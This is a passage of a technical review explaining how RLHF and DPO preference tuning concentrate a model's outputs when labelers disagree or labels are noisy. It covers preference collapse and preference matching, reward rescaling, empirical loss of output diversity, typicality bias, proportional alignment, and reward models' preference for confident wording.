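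The penalty opposes this drift, but only weakly when β is small. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions and two equally rewarded regions, Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that a standard reinforcement learning method kept both regions at every positive β they tried. In a language model, however, random sampling may give one of two equally rewarded replies an early lead that a weak penalty doesn't correct before training ends.

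### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that standard RLHF suppresses minority preferences even when the reward model is perfect. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the policy virtually ignores a minority. In their example, a 70% preference becomes a probability above 99% at β = 0.1. By the formula above, a 62% preference is enough to pass 99% at that β if the reference model gives both responses equal probability.

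Xiao and colleagues also object to the reference model's influence on the policy. Even at β = 1, the policy matches the labelers only if the reference model gives both replies the same probability. In the running example, 80% of labelers prefer A. If the reference model gave A 9 times the probability of B, the policy would give A 97% of the time (odds of 36 to 1). If it gave B 9 times the probability of A, the policy would give A only 31% of the time. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing KL with other measures in the same family doesn't remove this bias.

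They sampled pairs of replies to the same prompts and found that the reference model's relative probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that reply length causes this, since each extra token makes a reply less probable. Comparing individual replies probably overstates the model's bias between points of view. Any one long consoling reply is improbable, but there may be many ways to console someone, and together they could be as common as practical replies.

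Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the penalty with a reward for variety:

maximize: average of [r(y) − log π(y)]

The average of −log π(y) is the policy's entropy, measured with natural logarithms. The objective is the same as RLHF with β = 1 and a reference model that gives every reply equal probability, so its solution is exp(r(y)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all replies. That gives A 80% and B 20%, whatever the starting policy. Xiao and colleagues derived the added term by treating it as an unknown function of the reply's probability, requiring that the matching policy be optimal, and solving the resulting differential equation. Apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, −log π is the only solution. Its weight must be 1, because half the weight would square the odds from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1.

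The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution over replies, that training finds the best one, and that the reward model reflects what labelers want. Label noise breaks the third assumption. With 30% of labels flipped, a matching policy would give B 38% of the time, and 18 of those 38 percentage points would come from mistakes. Of the training objectives covered so far, this one turns labelers' errors into randomness most directly.

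Applied literally, preference matching also produces gibberish. A nonsense reply that scores 10 points below A gets only 1/22,000 of A's probability, but there are far more than 22,000 nonsense replies, so together they can be more likely than A. Xiao and colleagues report that one of their models, OPT-1.3B, reached a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is per token, and low values usually mean fluent text. The other model, Llama-2-7B, stayed at about 7 but still answered one prompt by repeating "thank" over and over.

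They therefore use a conditional version of the objective, which rewards entropy where the reference model's probability is at least a threshold α and keeps the ordinary penalty elsewhere. They tried thresholds of 0.1 to 0.5, which presumably apply to single tokens, since almost no complete reply has a probability as high as 10%.

To test it, they trained both models on a version of HH-RLHF and measured the divergence between each policy's relative probabilities for two sampled replies and the reward model's, where zero is a perfect match. The conditional version reduced the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The Llama result is still a poor match. If the measure uses natural logarithms, a policy that always chose a reply with a relative probability of only 21% under the reward model would also have a divergence of 1.57.

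Closer matching also didn't make the replies more varied by the paper's measure. At β = 1 and α = 0.3, Llama's entropy was 0.79, compared with 1.05 after standard RLHF, and its replies were more than twice as long. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold steers the model toward replies that were already probable. They compared the policies only with the reward model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the policies came closer to the spread of human opinion.

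### Why the objective calls for a concentrated policy

GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same closed form but want every high-reward reply to have a high probability, whether or not the proportions match anyone's preferences. They mainly argue that the usual objective often rules this out, so a policy can lose variety because training worked, and better optimization or unlimited computing power wouldn't help.

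The closed form fails their goal in two ways. First, it turns small differences in reward into exponential differences in probability. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reply that scores 0.1 higher than another becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely. Second, when rewards are equal, the policy keeps the reference model's imbalance, and no value of β can correct this.

When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β decides which reply wins. Two replies end up equally likely when

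r(B) − r(A) = β × [log π_ref(A) − log π_ref(B)]

Suppose the reference model favors B over A by 9 to 1, and A's reward is 1.39 higher. The policy is equally likely to produce either reply when β = 1.39 / ln 9, or about 0.63. It mostly produces B when β is above that value and almost always produces A when β is well below it. In a simulation with two good answers, GX-Chen and colleagues predicted that the favored answer would switch at β = 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

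Some methods measure the divergence in the other direction, from the reference model to the policy, on the theory that this preserves variety. The best policy is then

π(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. In the running example with β = 0.1, A's share would be 96.5% with clean labels and 90.8% with 30% of them flipped. This is much less extreme than a million to one, though B's share still shrinks toward zero as β does.

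GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the reward. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good reply and chooses as an anchor, z, the good reply that the reference model finds most probable. Every good reply y then receives the reward

r(z) + β × [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

while the others keep their original rewards. The bonus for an unusual reply exactly offsets its low starting probability, so all good replies end up equally likely. In the running example, the policy would give A and B 50% each if both clear the threshold. If only A does, it would still be favored by a million to one. The labelers' 80–20 split never appears, and label noise matters only if it changes which replies count as good.

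In the number task, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts, treating the top-scoring replies in each batch as good. The best MARA version gave an average of 4.6 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, compared with 3.9 for a standard method and 4.0 before training. An independent reward model also scored it higher. On another measure, based on how similar the replies were in meaning, MARA and the standard methods barely differed, and all scored below the model before training.

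Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reply's reward by its current probability, which makes the trained model's probabilities proportional to the rewards. This suits tasks where zero reward means failure, but not Bradley–Terry scores, which have no natural zero. With scores of 1.39 and 0, the model would always give A, while with 11.39 and 10, which describe the same preference, it would give A about 53% of the time.

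### When training rescales the rewards

A smaller reward gap makes the policy less decisive if rewards are used unscaled. Many pipelines rescale rewards first, which can widen the gap again.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, samples a group of replies to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group with one A and one B, A gets +1 and B gets −1 whether the gap was 1.39 or 0.49. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) says that for groups of two, the result resembles methods that train on pairwise preferences instead of scores.

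If A and B are the only replies and A scores higher, A gets +1 when paired with B and 0 when paired with another A. B gets −1 when paired with A and 0 when paired with another B. A's average advantage is therefore always exactly 1 higher than B's. With the ordinary penalty and a reference model that gives both replies equal probability, the odds of A over B settle at e^(1/β). At β = 0.1, they are about 22,000 to one for any pair, even one that labelers split 51–49. Random label flips make no difference unless they reverse the order of the scores. If training subtracts the average score but doesn't divide by the spread, the odds again depend on the size of the gap, as in ordinary RLHF.

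Other pipelines use one scale for all prompts. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a system that samples replies from the starting model before reinforcement learning and uses their statistics to normalize every reward afterward. As in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, dividing by a common spread cancels any change that multiplies all the reward gaps by the same factor.

But random flips compress large gaps the most, so rescaling can't fully undo the compression. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of three kinds of prompt. Each prompt has two replies, and labelers split 60–40 on the first kind, 80–20 on the second and 99–1 on the third. The table shows what happens if 30% of labels flip and the pipeline then restores the original overall spread of scores, with each prompt's scores centered on zero.

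| Labelers' split | Gap, clean labels | Gap, 30% flipped | Gap after rescaling | Share of A after rescaling, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 69% |
| 80–20 | 1.39 | 0.49 | 2.42 | 92% |
| 99–1 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 4.09 | 98% |

Restoring the spread multiplies every gap by about 4.9. This returns the 99–1 pair's gap nearly to its size with clean labels and makes the gaps of the two contested pairs much larger than they were with clean labels. Noise followed by rescaling can therefore make a policy more decisive on questions that divide people and slightly less decisive on questions where they agree. The exact figures depend on the mix of prompts, but the direction of the effect follows from the fact that noise shrinks large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones.

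A developer can also rescale the rewards without meaning to. If noisy labels leave the reward gaps small and the policy hardly improves, an obvious response is to lower β, which has the same effect as scaling up all the rewards. Xiao and colleagues suggest that β may help correct the scale of the scores when the reward model has overfitted its training data.

### Whether concentration is a fault

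Optimization is meant to choose the better reply. Rafailov and colleagues observe that a language model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers. The same reasoning applies to labeler errors. Suppose 20 of 100 labelers carelessly pick the reply that says 2 PM for the user who wants to reschedule something to 10 AM. A preference-matching policy would give the wrong time to one user in five, while the standard policy at β = 0.1 would almost never do so. The standard policy in effect takes a majority vote, which is more reliable than any one labeler when labelers err independently.

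That defense depends on the reward model ranking the replies correctly. If it has memorized a flipped label, or if most labelers share the same mistake, the policy learns to choose the wrong reply just as consistently.

The argument is weaker when people disagree because they want different things. If 80 people want practical help and 20 want consolation, neither reply is better for everyone, and a policy that always gives practical help fails the same 20 people. Xiao and colleagues ask for preference matching only on prompts like these, where the answer depends on opinion or taste.

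Even here, copying the split would satisfy fewer users than always giving A. If users are divided in the same way as labelers and each gets a reply at random in those proportions, 68% get the kind they prefer (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% if every reply is A. Copying the split helps when the spread itself is useful, for instance when someone wants many different ideas or a simulated range of opinions. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, which needs to know whether its customers split 90–10 or 20–80. A model could also give the chain the proportions instead of answering at random.

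Standard training applies the same β to every prompt, regardless of why labelers disagreed. A β low enough to suppress the wrong meeting time will also suppress the consoling reply.

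## What happens to the variety of a model's outputs

At common penalty strengths, the ideal policy almost always gives the answer with the higher reward, even when the reward gap is modest, so disagreement among labelers should seldom appear as randomness. Real training does not fully reach this ideal, but researchers can check how close it comes by giving a tuned model the same prompt many times and counting the different answers.

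### Ten answers to the same question

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) tested Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, on TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions that invite popular misconceptions. Liu drew ten answers to each question and sorted them into groups. On 40% of the questions, all ten fell into a single group.

Most of this uniformity comes from tuning. The tuned model's answers formed a single group on 28.5% of the first 200 questions, compared with 1.0% for the same model straight after pretraining. Tuning reduced the average number of groups from 9.3 to 3.6.

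The figures depend heavily on the grouping method. Liu's main method groups two answers if their pairs of adjacent characters overlap by at least 40%, which measures wording more than meaning. Liu also used embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. With embeddings, all the answers fell into a single group for 79% of the questions. A stricter method, which requires each answer to logically imply the other, found a single group for only 6% to 9% of the 200-question subset.

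Short answers also inflate the count. Liu capped answers at 40 tokens in the main comparisons. In a test on 50 questions, the share of questions with a single group of answers fell from 32% at that cap to 10% at 100 tokens and 8% at 200. The base model's share stayed near zero at every length, so tuning clearly reduced variety, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

It is fine for a model to give the same answer every time if the answer is right. In one of Liu's examples, all ten replies gave the correct answer that watermelon seeds pass harmlessly through the body. Replies about what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride were split between the popular misquotation and the historical wording. Liu suggests that replies still vary where the pretraining texts conflict. If so, the remaining randomness reflects disagreement among the people who wrote those texts, which may differ from disagreement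 among labelers.

### Which stage removes the variety

Before preference tuning, most models go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate example replies. This stage normally uses no preference labels, so noise or disagreement in those labels can't have caused any loss of variety there.

Liu measured the variety of outputs from two open models, Zephyr and Tulu-3, after each stage of training, using 200 questions and the character-pair method. Tulu-3's last stage combined DPO with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

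| Stage | Zephyr, single group | Zephyr, average groups | Tulu-3, single group | Tulu-3, average groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0% | 9.28 | 0% | 9.46 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 | 0% | 9.02 |
| Preference tuning | 4.0% | 8.01 | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Liu concludes that DPO is the main cause of the collapse, but these numbers support that only weakly. The rise from 1.5% to 4.0% amounts to five questions. Zephyr's average number of groups fell about equally at both stages, and Tulu-3's rose in the last stage. The entropy of Zephyr's individual tokens supports Liu's conclusion better. It fell from 1.18 to 1.06 nats (units based on natural logarithms) during supervised fine-tuning, then to 0.78 after DPO.

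On a different measure, the same model changed mainly at the earlier stage. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had Zephyr write very short stories and used an unrelated base model to measure how predictable each one was. The average surprise per token fell by 24.9% at supervised fine-tuning and was 24.0% below the starting level after DPO, so DPO didn't make the stories more predictable. Predictability isn't the same as variety, though, since ten different stories can all be conventional.

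In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3, an open seven-billion-parameter model. They sampled 16 replies to each prompt, measured how much the replies differed in meaning, and averaged the results over 15 tasks. The table gives changes in this variety as a share of the pretrained model's variety.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
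|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

Think's supervised examples came from two teacher models. Instruct started from Think's supervised model, then trained on examples from more sources and regained some of the lost variety. That left more variety for DPO to remove. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the mix of training data affects where the loss occurs. RL-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, kept most of its variety, so optimizing a reward doesn't always cause a large loss.

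Results also vary by task. DPO slightly increased variety on three math and code tasks for Think and on one math task for Instruct. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions. The task may matter a great deal for Tulu-3. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, had the 70-billion-parameter version continue poems. The variety score of its continuations fell from 45.4% before tuning to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. Liu found almost no loss of variety when the 8-billion-parameter version answered factual questions.

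Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the decline in variety remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems. The rest of the decline came from having fewer wrong answers, which developers would want.

The result closest to randomness on divisive subjects came from PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics. The Think model lost 78% of its variety in meaning on PRISM, but an automatic classifier still found more contradiction than agreement between its replies. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was expressing different positions or was incoherent. They also had no record of how labelers had disagreed on those topics, so the contradictions can't be traced to that disagreement.

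### Describing a split and reproducing it

A stricter test is to tell a model what proportions to produce. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) called GPT-4o 200 times for each of several target distributions, at a temperature of 1. Asked to choose evenly among five options, the model gave the same one in 94.3% of calls. Asked to give A 70% of the time and B 30%, it always gave A. With the percentages swapped, it always gave B, so the instruction affected its choice but did not make it produce the requested mixture.

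Raising the temperature couldn't fix this. On some targets, the model's score for its top option was 14 nats above the next, which means odds of about a million to one. Getting a 70–30 mixture from those scores would take a temperature of about 17, but the highest setting available was 2.

Jang and colleagues then compared three smaller models before and after tuning, using total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. The average distance was 0.19 to 0.20 for the pretrained models and 0.34 to 0.54 for the tuned ones. It rose even for Mistral-7B, whose developers describe its tuning as supervised, with no RLHF. Llama-3.1-8B, though, came closer to the 70–30 target after tuning (0.02) than before (0.15). In OLMo-2, whose intermediate versions are public, the distance grew at every stage, from 0.24 after pretraining to 0.32, 0.41 and then 0.44.

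The same GPT-4o could describe the targets almost perfectly, with an average distance of 0.03, but this test was easy because the instructions stated the proportions. A harder test used 100 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. The researchers asked GPT-4o to answer each question as 100 different people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers were 0.46 away from the real survey results. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o to estimate the distribution of answers in a single request, the distance was 0.22.

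In a smaller test, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57% of the combinations of person and question. A real person might answer that consistently too, but 100 different descriptions should have produced a realistic spread of answers, and they didn't. Matching the descriptions to actual survey respondents didn't help, but varying the order of the options and the wording of the question reduced the distance to 0.36.

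The gap between describing a split and reproducing it makes sense if the model's distribution over replies has collapsed. A model that always gives its most likely reply can answer "About 80% prefer A" every time it is asked about the split, but when asked to choose, it will pick the same option every time. To reproduce the split, it would have to give A a probability of 80% and B a probability of 20%.

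Zhang and colleagues use this to recover variety. Their method, verbalized sampling, asks for several replies with a probability attached to each. On the poem task, Tulu-3 after DPO kept 66.8% of its original variety with this method and 23.8% with ordinary requests. The stated probabilities may not cause the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested GPT-4o on simple questions with many valid answers. A plain request for all the answers covered 92.8% of them within the first 100, while the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6%.

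A model's description of people's preferences can also be consistent but wrong. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight models for the probability that a traveler would choose each of 300 airports, and ran similar tests with restaurants and products. Each model's favorites stabilized after a few repetitions, but different models favored different airports. Llama models of different sizes named the same top five less than 13% of the time. Changing the model shifted the results more than changing the description of the traveler did, so a consistent estimate from one model is poor evidence of what the public thinks.

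### A shared taste for familiar text

When labelers' views on content cancel out, a small preference that they all share can settle the matter. Zhang and colleagues argue that people tend to prefer familiar, predictable text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the reply's actual usefulness, log π_ref measures how typical the reply is under the reference model, and α is the strength of the bias. Their version also has a noise term, but it is the same for every reply to a prompt and cancels out. Putting this reward into the closed-form policy gives

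π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r_true(y)/β) × exp((α/β) log π_ref(y))

The last factor is π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, so

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Suppose two replies are equally useful, and the reference model gives the first a probability of 60% and the second 40%. Without the bias, the policy keeps those probabilities. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, so the odds of the first reply rise from 1.5 to 2.25 and its probability rises to 69%. In the running example, the reference model gives A and B equal probability, so the bias favors neither.

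A taste that all labelers share doesn't average out the way random label flips do. It biases every label in the same direction, so collecting more labels makes the reward model learn it more precisely.

To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer that human raters had judged equally correct, and checked whether the more typical reply got the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated the strength of the bias, α, at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. A reply one standard deviation more typical than the other had a 59% to 60% chance of getting the higher rating (odds of 1.42 to 1.47).

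Matching the replies on correctness rules out one obvious explanation, but clear, well-organized writing may still be both easier to predict and more helpful. In four other datasets, the preferred reply was also the more typical one 54% to 62% of the time, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't control for correctness there, and GPT-4 rather than people labeled one of them.

The fitted α must also be adjusted for reply length before it goes into the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole reply. For two replies of n tokens each, the exponent consistent with their estimate is 1 + α/(βn). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, that gives 1.57 for 10 tokens and 1.06 for 100, which would turn a 60–40 split into 65–35 and 61–39, respectively. Without the adjustment, the exponent would be 6.7 and the split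 would become 94–6.

The bias can still change the probability of individual replies a good deal. At β = 0.1, labelers' odds of 1.42 in favor of a more typical reply multiply its relative probability in the policy by about 33 (1.42¹⁰). For replies of 100 tokens, though, the reference model already makes the more typical reply over 10²⁶ times as likely, so an extra factor of 33 changes little. Typicality bias is real in HelpSteer, but on these figures it probably can't explain most of the measured loss of variety.

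Language models that act as labelers could make the problem worse if tuning strengthened their preference for predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by having each version of Zephyr and OLMo-2 choose the better of two stories written by the other model family. They estimated that no tuned version's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. But the study used only ten story prompts, so it can't rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

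### Training on many people's answers

Fiction shows how concentrated model outputs can become. Across stories from 20 language models, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, found that two randomly chosen characters had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. This kind of figure is a collision probability, the chance that two independent draws match:

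C = Σ p_i²

If 80% of people choose A and 20% choose B, their collision probability C is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) divides a model's collision probability by that of the people it should resemble. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. In the example above, a policy that always gives A has a ratio of 1/0.68, or 1.47, while one that gives A and B equally often has a ratio of 0.74. The ratio measures only variety, so a policy that gave B 80% of the time would also have a ratio of 1, even though most people choose A.

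Skobelev and colleagues applied this to four small tuned models, using answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four started with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, so they repeated themselves more than the respondents did. After supervised fine-tuning on enough real answers, all four had ratios close to 1 on every survey. In a second experiment, which used programs people had written to solve coding problems, the models' ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, and training moved them toward 1 from above and below.

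Supervised training can restore variety because its loss is lowest when the model matches the data. If 80 of 100 example replies are A and 20 are B, the average loss is

−0.8 log π(A) − 0.2 log π(B)

which is lowest when the policy gives A 80% of the time. As B's probability approaches zero, the loss grows without limit. Average reward behaves differently. It rises steadily as probability moves to the higher-scoring reply, so without a penalty the best policy always gives A.

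The researchers also prove that the gap between the model's collision probability and the target's can't exceed the square root of KL(target ‖ model), so the model's variety must approach the target's as the fit improves. For example, if the target is 80–20 and the model gives 90–10, the KL divergence is 0.044, so the gap can be at most 0.21. The actual gap is 0.14.

With limited data, supervised training can err in either direction. Skobelev and colleagues split the average error in collision probability into three parts:

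average gap = variance + squared bias + 2 × Σ p_i b_i

Here p_i is the target probability of answer i, and b_i is the model's average probability for that answer over many training runs, minus p_i. The first two parts can only make the model's outputs less varied than the target, but the third part can be negative, which pushes them towards more variety. If a model starts at 50–50 and has learned almost nothing about an 80–20 target, the variance is zero, the squared bias is 0.18 and the third part is −0.36. The total is −0.18, so the model's outputs are too varied.

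The variance between training runs matters most when a model has only one example for each prompt and memorizes it. If 80% of labelers would answer A and 20% would answer B, then over many runs, each with a newly sampled label, 80% of the models would learn A and 20% would learn B. Their average would match the labelers exactly, but each model would always give the same answer to that prompt. The bias is then zero and the variance is 0.32, which raises the collision probability (the chance that two answers sampled from the same model match) from 0.68 to 1. To learn a spread of answers, a model therefore needs several answers to the same prompt, or prompts similar enough for it to pool them.

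This helps explain why supervised fine-tuning preserves variety in some cases and destroys it in others. The survey models learned from many people's answers, while Olmo 3 Think learned from two teacher models. Supervised fine-tuning also teaches a model to repeat mistakes in its examples about as often as they appear there.

### Building the split into the policy

Some researchers want preference tuning to preserve disagreement. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to how reward maximization handles near-ties. If slightly more than half of people prefer A, RLHF without a penalty always gives A, and a tiny shift in opinion makes it always give B. With 51 labels for A and 49 for B, two mistaken labels would be enough to reverse the outcome.

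They propose a rule called population-proportional alignment. Let w(y) be the share of people for whom reply y is the first choice. The policy must satisfy

π(y) ≥ a × w(y) for every reply y

where a is greater than 0 and at most 1. At a = 1 the policy matches the shares exactly, and smaller values allow more departure. Even a weak form of the rule prevents the policy from ignoring a group completely. Kim and colleagues prove that RLHF without a penalty breaks the rule for every value of a.

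One way to satisfy the rule exactly is to pick a person at random and give that person's favorite reply. With only two replies, comparisons provide enough information to do this, because the share of people who choose A is the share who like A best. With three or more, Kim and colleagues prove that pairwise comparisons don't always determine the shares, even with unlimited, error-free labels.

For example, in each of these two populations, the practical reply A, the consoling reply B and the mixed reply C each beat each of the others exactly half the time.

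| | Half the people rank | The other half rank | First choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | A, C, B | B, C, A | A 50%, B 50% |
| Population 2 | C, A, B | B, A, C | C 50%, B 50% |

C is nobody's first choice in the first population but is the first choice of half the people in the second. The two populations produce identical comparison data, so no algorithm that uses only those data can give both the right mixture.

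The comparisons do limit what share of people could like each reply best. Everyone who likes A best votes for it in every comparison, so A's share of first choices can't exceed its lowest win rate. In this example, each reply could be the favorite of between none and half of the people. Kim and colleagues work out which shares are compatible with the comparisons and build a policy that guarantees a weaker form of proportionality. Developers can adjust a setting to move from this mixture toward the reply that beats every other by majority vote, if there is one.

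The method turns labelers' disagreement into randomness in the policy. Like preference matching, it also passes on their errors, because it cannot distinguish mistaken votes from correct ones.

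## When disagreement turns into hedged wording

When labelers disagree, a model could give everyone a compromise H, such as the mixed reply C, instead of alternating between A and B. If labelers compare H with both A and B, whether training favors H depends on how much each side likes it.

### A compromise that both sides accept

Suppose half the labelers value A at 2, H at 1 and B at −2, and the other half value A at −2, H at 1 and B at 2. Each labeler chooses between two replies by the Bradley–Terry formula, using the difference in value. The first group picks H over A with probability σ(1 − 2), or 27%, and the second with probability σ(1 + 2), or 95%. Averaged over both groups, H beats A 61% of the time. By symmetry, H also beats B 61% of the time, and A beats B half the time.

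A reward model can fit all three results exactly by giving A and B the same score and scoring H higher by ln(0.61/0.39), or 0.45. At β = 0.1, with a reference model that gives the three replies equal probability, the odds of H over either A or B are e^4.5, or about 90 to 1. H's probability is therefore 90/(90 + 1 + 1), or 98%.

Suppose both groups value H at −0.5. The first group picks H over A with probability σ(−2.5), or 8%, and the second with probability σ(1.5), or 82%, for an average of 45%. H's score is then 0.21 below A's and B's, so its odds against each are about 0.12 to 1, and the policy picks it with probability 0.12/(0.12 + 1 + 1), or 6%. The policy picks A and B 47% of the time each, so the same disagreement now produces randomness instead of hedging.

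The table adds other values of H and the effect of flipping 30% of the labels at random.

| Value of H to both groups | H's win rate against A or B | H's score minus A's | Share of H | Share of H, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.45 | 98% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.21 | 81% | 54% |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 33% | 33% |
| −0.5 | 45% | −0.21 | 6% | 18% |
| −1 | 39% | −0.45 | 0.5% | 8% |

The compromise answer, H, neither gains nor loses share when its value is 0, which is the average of the values the two groups give A. Random label flips move H's share toward the one-third it had in the reference model, so they make a popular compromise less common and an unpopular one more common.

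A compromise has the best chance on questions that split labelers nearly in half. If both groups value H at 1, H has the highest score only while the larger group makes up less than about 70% of labelers. When the group that likes A makes up 80%, A's fitted score is 0.25 above H's, and the policy gives A about 92% of the time.

These figures assume that labelers sometimes pick the reply they value less. If they never did, every pair would split 50–50, as in Kim and colleagues' example of two populations. The policy would then keep the reference model's even shares, whether H was worth 1 or −0.5.

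When people waver, H wins in the first case because they waver more on close choices. The group that slightly prefers A to H picks H 27% of the time, while the group that strongly prefers H to A picks A only 5% of the time. Noise that depends on how close the choice is therefore gives the reward model information about how strongly people feel, which lets it identify a good compromise.

### How labelers treat words of doubt

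H hedges by covering two views without expressing doubt. A model can also hedge by admitting doubt ("I'm not sure, but a list might help") or by being vague ("There are many ways to cope with this"). Labelers and reward models treat these three kinds of hedging differently.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for words of doubt and certainty in four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF. Words of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Words of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Labelers evidently leaned toward plain statements and slightly against doubt, and they didn't reward displays of confidence.

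Preference tuning can amplify a slight preference. If two replies differed only in whether they expressed doubt, these rates would imply odds of 4.47/5.02, or 0.89, that the doubtful reply is preferred. At β = 0.1, tuning raises those odds to the tenth power, which gives 0.31, so the probability of the doubtful reply relative to the other would fall by more than two-thirds.

However, the labelers may have been reacting to mistakes. Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions, mostly with instructions to express their certainty. Answers containing words of doubt were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers containing words of certainty. Labelers who cared only about correctness would therefore also reject doubtful replies more often. The dataset counts don't control for correctness.

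The same researchers compared models before and after RLHF. When asked to express how certain they were, base models and models with only supervised fine-tuning used more words of doubt than of certainty, while models tuned with RLHF did the reverse. In a separate test, 25 participants saw the opening of an answer and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When the opening expressed doubt, they looked up the answer themselves about 90% of the time. So a model that only drops its words of doubt already sounds confident to users.

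### Reward models prefer confident wording

The bias is much stronger in reward models than in the labels. Zhou and colleagues took an open reward model trained on the four datasets and had it score questions about capital cities followed by openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 5.89-point gap between plain and doubtful openings means a 99.7% preference for the plain one. The reward model was trained on full replies, so testing it on fragments like these may exaggerate the gap.

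A test with complete answers found the same bias in newer models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before answers to knowledge and reasoning questions and scored them with five reward models, most of them close to the state of the art. An ideal reward model would still rank a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one, but hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When a wrong answer was scored with and without the hedge, all five models usually gave the plain version the higher score.

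Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how stated numerical confidence affects reward scores. They took pairs of good and bad replies from RewardBench and appended a high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) confidence score to each reply. The table gives the results for ArmoRM, a reward model, and for a DPO-trained version of Tulu 2, whose implicit rewards they used to score the replies.

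| Share of comparisons in which the model favored | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| The good reply, with no confidence scores | 92% | 75% |
| High confidence over low, on the same good reply | 97% | 60% |
| High confidence over low, on the same bad reply | 87% | 59% |
| The good reply with low confidence over the bad one with high | 41% | 64% |

High confidence is appropriate on a good reply, but preferring it on a bad one shows bias. For ArmoRM, the appended number could outweigh the difference in quality between the replies. The DPO model had a far weaker form of the same bias.

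### What this does to stated confidence

Leng and colleagues then trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. They used two ways of prompting to ask the models how confident they were in their answers to questions from six datasets. They report that PPO generally worsened calibration, but in their table the ECE of stated confidence rose in 11 of the 24 comparisons and fell in 13.

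Accuracy also changed, which hides a more consistent rise in confidence. If a model's stated confidence exceeds its accuracy at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that estimate, average confidence rose in all 24 comparisons, from about 94.5% to 95.6%. These models were therefore already very overconfident before PPO, and ordinary PPO raised their confidence only slightly.

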